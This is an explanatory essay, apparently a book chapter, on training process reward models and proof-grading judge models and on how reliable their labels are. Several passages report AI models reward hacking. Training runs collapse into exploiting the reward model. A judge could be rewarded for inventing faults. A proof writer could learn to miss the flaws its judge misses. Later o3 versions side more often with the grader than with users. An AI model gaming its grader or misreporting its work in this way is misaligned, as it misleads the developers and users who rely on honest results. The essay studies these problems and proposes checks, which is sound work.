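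PRM800K was expensive, and researchers soon looked for a way to label steps without annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, a program gives a language model the solution up to that point, has it write several endings, and compares their answers with the answer key. The soft label is the share of endings that are correct. The hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise.

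Applied to the pens trace with eight endings per step, the method might give these results (the counts are invented).

| Last step shown | Endings that reach 37 | Soft label | Hard label | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 5 = 41 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| 41 + 4 = 45 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | No |

One of the eight endings after the false step accounts for the pens the shop gave away and corrects the total. One such ending is enough to give the false step a hard label of "correct". Both labels estimate the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the step. That chance depends on the step, the difficulty of the rest of the problem and the skill of the model that writes the endings.

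Both kinds of mistake can be common. If a model recovers from a false step 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight endings will succeed and the false step will get a 1. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time even from a correct step, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight endings will fail and the correct step will get a 0.

In Math-Shepherd, the hard labels matched the researchers' own labels on 86% of 160 steps from school problems when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four endings per step. With more endings, accuracy fell, because a false step was more likely to have at least one ending that reached the right answer. The labels used for training were probably less accurate, since they came from a 7-billion-parameter model writing eight endings per step.

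In reinforcement learning, the process reward model still raised one small model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. The process reward model also chose better answers on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. The paper attributes this to its dataset, which was four times larger and contained solutions from the kind of model being tested, whereas PRM800K's solutions came from a version of GPT-4.

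### Human, judge-model and sampled labels compared

Whether human labels seem necessary depends on how the model is tested. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same base model on labels from different sources and tested each version in two ways. In the first test, the model picked the solution it rated best out of eight, and succeeded if that solution's final answer was right. In the second, it had to find the first error in each ProcessBench solution or recognise that there was none.

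| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled endings, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled endings, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, the same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three reward models with the highest ProcessBench scores rank in the reverse order when used to pick an answer from eight solutions. Sampled labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what the answer-picking test measures. But the differences in that test are small, and a majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all four reward models.

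On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on the new sampled labels accepted only 54% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 86%. One would expect this gap if sampling had often given a 0 to correct steps in very hard problems. On school problems, where most endings succeed, the model trained on sampled labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2).

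Zhang and colleagues also looked at ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning. The rates they report imply that the model trained on PRM800K located the error in 174 of these 521 cases, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data in 19. Some other published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. This suggests that, although they were trained on step labels, they were mostly checking the answer, as outcome reward models do.

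Only the second and third rows of the table compare labelling methods fairly, because the human labels cover different solutions to different problems. ProcessBench uses first-error labels from experts, much like PRM800K's, which may favour models trained on PRM800K. The judge model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from 2024, and a current model would probably give better labels.

Combining two automatic methods worked better than either alone. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the sampled endings and the judge model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A reward model trained on those found errors about as well as one trained on the judge model's labels for all of them. A model trained on a larger set, filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. The best automatic labels therefore beat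 the human ones, but with far more data, and only after the team had discarded much of what either method produced.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on where the labels came from. Zhang and colleagues found that the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judge model, while the last score worked better for models trained on sampled endings. Models of the second kind estimate the chance of success at each step, and the last estimate already takes the whole solution into account. The earlier scores estimate the chance of the same outcome, so multiplying them together would not give the chance of success.

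### What disagreement teaches a reward model

Suppose a solution to the pens problem contains the line "3 × 12 is about 40". Two annotators accept it as a rough check, and the third marks it as wrong. A majority vote turns this into a label of 1. A soft target keeps the proportion, 2/3, and the penalty becomes

−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives (2/3)/q = (1/3)/(1 − q), so 2(1 − q) = q and q = 2/3. The model learns to predict the share of annotators who would accept the step. Training on the three labels separately has the same effect, because their average penalty is the same formula. Training on the majority vote instead pushes q toward 1, the same target as a unanimous vote to accept.

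Whether 2/3 is the better target depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the step can reasonably be read in two ways, 2/3 reflects that ambiguity. But suppose every step is either right or wrong, each equally often, and annotators independently mislabel 10% of them. A two-to-one majority is then correct 90% of the time, so the target should be 0.9 instead of 2/3. In that case, adjudicating the step and using the final label is better still.

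Soft targets also change how to interpret the product of a solution's step scores. If two thirds of annotators would accept each of six steps, the product is (2/3)⁶, or about 0.09, even though a majority would accept each step. A developer who trains on soft targets should check how the scores behave on long solutions before multiplying them.

Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels worked much better than soft ones after they filtered their data, but their soft label for a step was the share of completions from that step that reached the correct answer. A correct step in a hard problem might have a soft label of 0.25 even if every annotator would call it correct. Their result is therefore not evidence against soft labels based on annotators' judgments.

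Random labelling mistakes do limited damage if there are enough labels. Suppose annotators mislabel one step in ten, regardless of what the step contains. The model can then at best learn to predict 0.9 for right steps and 0.1 for wrong ones. Right steps still score higher, so the model can find the weakest step as well as before. Multiplying the step scores to rate a whole solution becomes less reliable. A flawless solution of 25 steps gets 0.9²⁵ = 0.072, slightly less than a four-step solution with one error (0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073). Using the minimum step score would be safer here.

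Mistakes that all annotators share don't average out. If they all check only the arithmetic, the model will learn to give steps like "41 + 4 = 45" a score close to 1. If steps 3 and 4 of the pens trace each score 0.98, the product of its step scores rises from 0.056 to 0.89. More labels of the same kind would only make the model more certain. If one annotator does notice the problem, a team that removes the annotators who agree least with the others may remove that person.

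Written labelling rules can introduce a similar bias. Under VersaPRM's rules, a step that takes extensive effort to verify is "BAD", even if it is correct. A reward model trained on such labels will give higher scores to steps that are easy to check. The developer may want this, but the scores will then reflect ease of checking as well as correctness.

The damage grows when developers use the scores as rewards. During reinforcement learning, a model tries many kinds of solution and repeats those that score well, so it will find the steps the reward model overrates and write more of them. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as exploiting systematic artifacts in the reward model. The model can't exploit random errors, because they don't recur in any recognisable kind of step.

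### Training on error categories as well

A scheme that records what kind of error each step contains gives the reward model more to learn from. Pala and colleagues used PathFinder-PRM to test whether this helps. The model evaluates each step in two passes. In the first, it predicts whether the step has a mathematical error, such as false arithmetic or a misapplied formula, and whether the step is inconsistent with the question or earlier steps. In the second, it uses both predictions to score the step. In the pens trace, "41 + 4 = 45" has no mathematical error, but it is inconsistent with the question.

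Most of the roughly 400,000 solutions came from PRM800K, whose annotators had not recorded error categories, so a language model assigned them to the steps that people had marked as negative. If the model found nothing wrong with a step, the team removed the example. The experiment therefore tests categories assigned by a model, with human labels as a check on whether there was an error.

To isolate the effect, the team trained one version that predicted only "error" or "no error" in the first pass and another that skipped the first pass.

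| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error categories, then a score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3% |
| One error label, then a score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4% |
| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5% |

PRMBench also tests how well a model finds errors, especially subtle ones. In guided search, another model solved problems while the reward model chose the best of eight candidates for each step. The version with categories came first on all three tests, but its lead on PRMBench over the version with a single error label was negligible.

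The lead in guided search is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from six extra problems solved on two very small problem sets. The lead is an average over six sets that counts each set equally, regardless of size. Judging from the percentages, the version with categories solved six problems instead of four on one of the small sets, and 25 instead of 21 on the other. On the remaining four sets, each version led twice.

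Pala and colleagues also trained PathFinder-PRM on PRM800K alone. It scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues reached with the same human labels. But the version that gave only a score, without the categories, reached 64.9, so nearly all of the improvement came from other differences in the training. The categories seem to help a little, and more when the training data are varied. Pala and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so some of the remaining differences may be chance.

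Two broad categories are also far fewer than most diagnostic annotation schemes use. With a dozen categories, some would have few examples, and confusion between similar categories would become part of the training signal. *BioPRM* (2026) extends the idea to laboratory protocols in biology, predicting the error type as well as judging each step.

### How much human labelling is still needed

Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model without step labels or an answer key. Instead, their method uses a language model to score each possible position of the first error. For each position, a program writes a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one. For an error in step 3 of the pens trace, the signs would be plus, plus, minus. The program then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model assigns to these signs, as in the first-error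 formula.

It does this for several solutions in a row, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Training then teaches the reward model to favour the positions that got high scores. The joint score can also be high when every solution gets the same error position, whatever the solutions contain, so the researchers had to correct for this.

On ProcessBench, the resulting model averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. That is a large gain without any labels, but the score is still below the 56.5 for PRM800K and the 73.5 for Zhang and colleagues' best model of similar size. The base models differ, so this comparison is rough. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their model may be worse than the others at locating errors, but argue that it does as well where reward models are useful.

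Their evidence from picking the best of eight solutions is weak. All ten reward models they compared, including their own, picked a correct answer between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. The ten include one that scores 27 on ProcessBench and one that scores 73.5, so this test hardly separates good error-finders from poor ones.

In reinforcement learning, a small mathematics model trained with the unsupervised reward model averaged 47.3% on three tests, compared with 43.2% when the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. With a reward model of the same design trained on PRM800K's labels, it reached 45.8% just before training collapsed into reward hacking (earning high scores without reasoning better). With a larger mathematics model, training with the human-labelled version collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds, while training with the unsupervised one showed no signs of hacking.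 Both reward models eventually failed with a general-purpose model. Gadetsky and colleagues don't know why their version is more robust, so it is too early to conclude that human labels make reward models easier to exploit.

A middle course is to combine a few step labels with many outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 20% of PRM800K and three times as many solutions with only a right-or-wrong label. After each step, its model estimates two probabilities: that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and that it repairs reasoning that was not. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

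pₜ = pₜ₋₁ × (1 − break) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) × repair

Suppose the pens trace has a value of 0.20 after "41 + 4 = 45", and the model next writes "Wait, the shop gives pens away, so 41 − 4 = 37". With a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90, the new value is 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.92. A product of step scores can never rise after a bad step. Because each value depends on the one before, a label on the final answer also helps to train the estimates for earlier steps. The method beat Zhang and colleagues' model by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning, though it also started from a newer base model.

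For mathematics problems with known answers, developers can train a useful process reward model with a small fraction of the human labels that PRM800K required, or with none. They still need human labels to test it. Without the expert labels in ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues would have seen only that four reward models scored within two percentage points of each other, with the one trained on human labels near the bottom.

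Step labels in other subjects depend more on people. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that work on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, the labeller also has to check each step against the passages. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scores with checks that a program can run, but this works only for steps with a precise specification. An argument about utilitarianism has no such specification and no answer key to compare sampled endings against, so labels for its steps have to come from people or from a judge model that people have tested.

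## Training judge models on expert grades

Developers can train a judge model to predict the single grade an expert gives to a whole proof or argument. Grading the whole text takes fewer labels than marking every step, and it suits critiques and other texts that don't divide neatly into steps. But a grade leaves out the expert's reasons, so the judge may learn to predict grades correctly without finding the faults the expert found.

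Some developers have the judge write an assessment that ends in a grade, and reward it when that grade is close to the expert's. Others skip the written assessment and directly adjust the probability that the judge assigns to each possible grade.

### Why the grade alone rewards invented faults

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that both writes and grades mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained the grading first (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof, had an earlier model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of the proofs. The experts used three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps.

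The judge reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. Its reward depends on the distance from the expert's score:

score reward = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

The training program multiplies this by a format reward, which is 1 if the judge writes both an assessment and a score in the required form and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an expert gives the pens trace a 0. A judge that also gives 0 gets the full reward if it identifies the real fault, "step 3 adds the 4 pens instead of subtracting them". It gets the same reward if it invents one, such as "step 1 multiplies 3 by 12 incorrectly" (3 × 12 is 36), because the formula compares only the scores. A judge could even learn that most proofs of very hard problems fail, give them all 0, and make up a reason each time.

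Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the judge's assessments too, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They used these labels to train a second judge, and its score became another factor in the reward:

reward = format reward × score reward × assessment score

In this table, the expert's score for the pens trace is 0, the format is always correct, and the assessment scores are invented.

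| Fault named by the judge | Judge's score | Score reward | Assessment score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 adds instead of subtracting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 multiplies incorrectly | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 contains a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On proofs kept out of training, the average assessment score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge scored the proofs as accurately as before. But the assessment scores came from the second judge, and its scores had just become part of the reward. Some of the rise could therefore come from assessments that the second judge scores higher but that are no more correct. Having experts score a fresh sample of assessments would show how much.

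A reward for the verdict alone can also damage the judge's reasoning. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on more than 20,000 proofs labelled right or wrong. The labels came from language models that agreed unanimously, and people checked samples of the labels. With only two verdicts, a random guess is right about half the time, so a judge could write repetitive or broken text and still be rewarded. In the runs that collapsed, severe degradation often followed within about 5 to 10 training steps of the first odd passages.

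Yang and colleagues added a model that cancelled the reward if the reasoning repeated itself, went in circles or jumped to a verdict. It looks only for anomalies in the writing, so a fluent description of an invented fault would still pass. They also changed how much long and short answers counted in training. Their largest judge then reached 82.4% accuracy on 238 proofs that people had labelled, compared with 72.5% before training.

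### Training a model to write proofs for the judge

Once DeepSeek's judge could score proofs, it supplied the reward for training a model to write them. When the researchers asked this model to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even if the judge easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward

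The self-assessment reward is calculated in the same way as the judge's reward, but with the judge's score in place of the expert's. If the assessment itself gets full marks and the format is correct, the rewards are as follows.

| Judge's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

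The model gets a reward of 0.24 for reporting that its proof has failed and 0 for denying it. This encourages accurate reporting only if the judge grades the proof correctly. If the judge misses a flaw and gives the proof a 1, the model gets 1.00 if it misses the flaw too, but at most 0.88 if it reports the flaw and gives itself 0.5. The reward then trains the model to miss the same flaws as the judge.

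As the model's proofs improved, the judge needed new labels for harder cases, and expert grading became slow. Shao and colleagues turned to repeated automated checks. The judge assessed each proof many times, and a majority of second checks decided whether the faults reported in each assessment were real. If enough valid assessments supported the lowest score given, the proof received that score. If no check found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. Shao and colleagues sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. They write that the labels matched expert judgement well but give no figure.

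Repeated assessments help if the judge sometimes detects a fault. If each assessment has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is a 43% chance that eight assessments all miss it, but only a 0.1% chance that 64 do. If the judge never detects that kind of fault, more assessments don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a score of 1.

The best evidence that this did not happen on a large scale comes from experts who graded the final proofs. For each contest problem, the system revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts found that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four of six from China's 2024 olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human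 score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, the model usually identified the real faults in its proof.

These 24 problems are a small sample, but the proofs had been heavily optimised against the judge before the experts saw them. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own judge assigned the scores and only DeepSeek's model had trained against it.

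### A single digit for an argument

LMCA has ratings for its critiques but few written explanations, so there is little expert reasoning for a judge to imitate. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* prompts the open model Qwen 3.6-27B to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The rating used is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each as its next output. The same model and critique always give the same rating, without repeated sampling.

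This model did only slightly worse without written reasoning. Its ranking error, which penalises putting critiques of one position in the wrong order, was 0.108 when it gave only a digit and 0.100 with reasoning. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

If such a judge were trained only to move its average towards the expert's rating, it could match that rating with very different sets of probabilities. For example, if the expert's rating of a critique corresponds to 4.5, a judge that puts half of its probability on 0 (worthless) and half on 9 (perfect) has an average of exactly 4.5. It would receive no penalty, even though it gives no probability to the scores in between.

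The researchers instead used a target spread around the expert's rating in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian). In its usual form, each digit *d* gets a weight of

exp(−(*d* − *r*)² / 2σ²)

where *r* is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ sets the width. Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the target and the judge's probabilities, much as with step labels:

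loss = −Σ target probability of *d* × log(judge's probability of *d*)

With *r* = 4.5 and a width of 1, chosen for illustration, the target puts about 35% of the probability on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and 2% on each of 2 and 7. A judge that matches this target has a loss of 1.42, the lowest possible. A judge that puts 49% on each of 0 and 9 and divides the rest equally has a loss of 5.99. The spread also allows for uncertainty in the expert's rating, because a near miss raises the loss much less than a distant one.

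The researchers trained on five different train/test splits of the data, with three epochs (passes through the training data) each. The error on the test critiques fell in all five, closing about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained for longer on one of the splits.

| Test critiques | Untrained | Three epochs | Twelve epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
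| Translated into Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The twelve-epoch judge had less than half the original error after training on 262 critiques, compared with 343 for the three-epoch judge. That is very little data for such an improvement. However, the twelve-epoch result comes from a single split of the data, and one person gave most of the ratings, so the judge may have learned some of her habits as well as a general standard.

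Much of the improvement came on worthless critiques. One test set had 58 written by models and 42 written by people. The untrained judge rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge rated none of them that high. A judge that had merely stopped giving high ratings would produce the same result. But lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change the order of the critiques, so it can't explain the lower ranking error.

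Rewording the critiques barely changed the ratings, and the trained judge kept its advantage, so it had not just memorised phrases. But a paraphrase also keeps the number of objections, their order and how general they are, and a judge could rely on any of these instead of the argument. The Mandarin translations keep these features too. After three epochs, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on the translations in two of the five test sets.

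A harder test would use pairs of critiques that look alike but differ in one decisive claim, such as the two about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. A judge that relies on general features would give both critiques in a pair about the same grade.

### What a proof grader's accuracy depends on

Developers can also have a strong model grade proofs without training it. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofGrader this way in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They had experts grade 435 model-written proofs, covering 145 competition problems, on a scale from 0 to 7. ProofGrader gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem, runs it five times and takes the median grade. Its grades differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points.

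The experts had used the same marking schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. To test how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues gave o3 other schemes for the same problems. The table shows results for single runs. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

| Material given to o3 with the proof | Average error in points | Within one point | Kendall's tau |
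|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and the experts' scheme | 0.96 | 76.5% | 0.50 |
| Reference solution and a new scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 | 70.0% | 0.52 |
| Reference solution and a scheme by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% | 0.46 |
| Neither | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

The new Gemini scheme came from the same model and prompt, so there is little reason to think it was worse, but it divided the points differently. Part of the agreement in the first row therefore comes from conventions that the grader shared with these experts, and the grader might agree less with experts who used another scheme. The ranking of proofs for the same problem hardly changed, so the choice of scheme matters less when the grader is only used to pick the best proof.

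Two experts came within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs they both graded. This agreement may look better than it is because the experts could consult an AI-written judgement before grading, and this can anchor their grades to the AI's.

Without a marking scheme or reference, o3 often overrated well-presented proofs. It gave one proof of a Putnam problem the full 7 points and called it essentially correct. With both, it found that a central inequality failed for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Of the 20 proofs whose scores differed most with and without these materials, 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. The complete ProofGrader still sometimes gave credit for a layout that mirrored the marking scheme when the proof's main claim was false.

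Average error can be the wrong measure of a grader's usefulness for training. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs. Their method generates 16 proofs of a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A proof's advantage is its score minus that average. If a grader scores every proof of a problem one point too high, the advantages stay the same and training is unaffected.

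Suppose the correct grades for three proofs are 2, 4 and 6.

| Grader | Grades | Average error in grades | Advantages | Average error in advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 2, 4, 6 | – | −2, 0, 2 | – |
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |

Grader A gives the better training signal even though Grader B is closer to the correct grades, so Qu and colleagues compared graders by their error in advantages. On 438 human-graded proofs, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, had an error of 1.21 points when told to follow the marking scheme strictly and 1.43 when given more flexible instructions. On proofs like those it would grade in training, its error was 1.19, compared with 1.16 for a model six times the size. Qu and colleagues chose the smaller model because it was faster and cheaper.

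For the second comparison, the reference grades came from Gemini 3 Pro, so mistakes that Gemini shares with the candidates don't count as errors. An average error of more than a point on a seven-point scale is large. Measuring advantages removes the effect of a grader's general leniency, but not of its bias toward certain kinds of proof. If a grader adds two points only to proofs with many section headings, training will produce more headings.

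*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested many newer models. The researchers made 48 solutions with known faults by planting errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded them independently, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. With the reference solution and marking scheme, every model's kappa stayed below 0.70, even when the researchers took the most common of 16 grades. Without those materials, the best model reached 0.53.

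The difference between 0.70 and 0.76 could be due to chance in a sample this small, particularly since the 48 solutions answer only six problems. The drop to 0.53 is more serious, because nobody has a marking scheme for a new theorem or a philosophy essay.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried having the model defend each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each defence is and put more of its effort into the promising grades. Compared with taking the most common of 16 grades given under ProofGrader's instructions, this method raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen 3.5-27B and from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, but left it at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

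When the Qwen model had the marking scheme, training it on solutions with errors planted by another model raised its kappa from 0.36 to 0.47. Without the scheme, its kappa was only 0.06 after training. The training data included other solutions to the same six problems, so the improvement to 0.47 may not carry over fully to new problems.

### Inferring the reasons behind a rating

If experts' reasons are missing, a model can try to reconstruct them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, gave a reasoning model the annotators' codebook and had it assess each item 16 times. They kept the first assessment whose rating matched the human one, and trained a smaller judge to write such assessments before giving a rating. The tasks included rating stories, student essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies.

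| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with people |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.197 |
| Trained on the ratings alone | 0.191 |
| Trained on inferred reasons and ratings | 0.281 |

The inferred reasons helped on average, though not on every task. Agreement on the complexity of stories rose from 0.177 to 0.463, but agreement on how engaging they were fell from 0.275 to 0.048. Among items rated by several people, the team had dropped those with the largest disagreements, so the judges were not tested on many of the hardest cases.

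The table doesn't show that the model recovered the annotators' reasoning, because with five possible ratings, random guessing would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. The model would usually produce a plausible justification even for a rating entered by mistake. The method keeps any reasons that lead to the human rating, a weakness it shares with DeepSeek's original score reward. A second judge could check whether the reasons are true of the text, as DeepSeek's second judge did for faults, and experts could rate a sample of the reasons.

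The judge trained only on ratings also stopped writing reasoning before its answer, so part of the difference may come from whether the judge reasons first rather than from the content of the inferred reasons. The LMCA judge improved greatly without reasons, which suggests that reasons are not always necessary. The two experiments used different models, tasks and losses, so they don't show when reasons help.

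The researchers also summarised the inferred reasons into more detailed codebooks and gave these to four leading commercial models, without any training. The models' average tau with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and they also agreed more with each other.

### What changes when a model is optimised against the judge

A test set measures how often a judge errs on texts already collected. Once a developer uses the judge's scores to select outputs or train a model, the outputs shift towards those the judge scores highly, whether or not those scores are correct.

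Selection alone inflates the scores. Suppose the true quality of proofs typically varies by one point and the judge adds a random error of the same size. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 proofs, its score will on average be about 2.5 points above the mean, of which about 1.25 points reflect true quality and the rest is the judge's error.

Selecting outputs by a judge's scores still brings some real gain if the judge's errors are random, but it may not if they are systematic. If one proof in a thousand contained a phrase that made the judge give full marks whatever the argument, a test set of 300 proofs would have a 74% chance of containing no such proof, and one or two would hardly change the judge's measured agreement with experts. But a developer who used the judge to pick the best of 1,000 proofs would have a 63% chance of including at least one among the candidates. Reinforcement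 learning on the judge's scores would make the phrase more common.

Ma and colleagues tested how well different methods select the best proof from a set. They had o3 write 16 new proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded all 464. The proofs with the highest expert grade for each problem averaged 4.62 points, and those ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14. A judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48, partly because it could not rank the proofs it accepted. Some methods that compare proofs in pairs showed signs of choosing worse proofs as the number of candidates grew.

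This experiment selected proofs but did not train on them, so it probably understates the danger. Training against a scoring model can fail outright. Gadetsky and colleagues trained models with a reward model built on PRM800K's human labels, and the training ended in reward hacking.

The QED-Nano team also checked their trained model for reward hacking. An experienced evaluator read a sample of its proofs and found no clear evidence of it. The evaluator agreed with the automatic grader, Gemini 3 Pro, on most problems, though Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher grades. They differed widely on one olympiad problem, where the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long computation. These results are reassuring, but the rewards during training came from a different grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and the model may have learned to exploit it in ways that Gemini doesn't reward.

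Training can produce exploitation just by reinforcing chance discoveries, but a model could also learn to aim for the grader's approval itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The two goals produce the same behaviour until someone moves the coin. Similarly, a model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that tries to do what its users want, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

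To separate the two, the researchers trained models on invented documents stating that the grader prefers one thing and that users or developers prefer another. They then counted how often the models followed each preference. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the documents must mention both sides. If they said only that the grader rewards a certain style of Python code, a helpful model might adopt the style because it assumed users liked it too.

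Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The result comes from one run, and the beliefs were artificial, but it suggests that training can strengthen a general tendency to satisfy the grader. Correcting one fault in the judge would not remove this tendency, because the model would look for whatever the corrected judge rewards.

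### Checks before and during training

The most informative check is to have experts grade new outputs at several stages of training and compare their average grade with the judge's. The results might look like this, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Stage of training | Judge's average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 100 steps | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 200 steps | 5.0 | 4.0 |
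| 300 steps | 5.8 | 3.5 |

Up to step 100, most of the rise in the judge's grades reflects better proofs. Between steps 100 and 200, the judge's average rises by 0.9 but the experts' by only 0.2, so the developer should stop and read the proofs. If grades typically vary by two points, grading 100 independent proofs per stage gives a margin of about ±0.55 on the difference between two stages, so the decline of 0.5 in the experts' average at the end would be uncertain. With 400 proofs per stage, the margin is ±0.28, and using the same problems at every stage usually narrows it further.

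The experts should not know which stage a proof comes from or how the judge scored it. They should grade a random sample, to estimate average quality, and a separate sample of the proofs the judge scored highest, where exploitation is most likely to show. They should also describe each fault in their own words, as in open coding, because the existing codebook won't have a category for a new trick.

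Several cheaper checks can run more often. Changing a sign in a correct proof should lower its score, and adding headings or confident phrases to a wrong proof should not raise its score. The developer can also swap in another valid marking scheme, or a judge from a different model family. The family matters because in Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.4 points on average but not o3's. A second judge can miss the same faults as the first, so agreement between them doesn't replace the experts.

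When the experts find a trick, the developer can add their grades to the judge's training data and retrain the judge. The developer then needs fresh expert grades on outputs optimised against the new judge, because testing it on the grades it was trained on would show only that it has learned to recognise the old trick.
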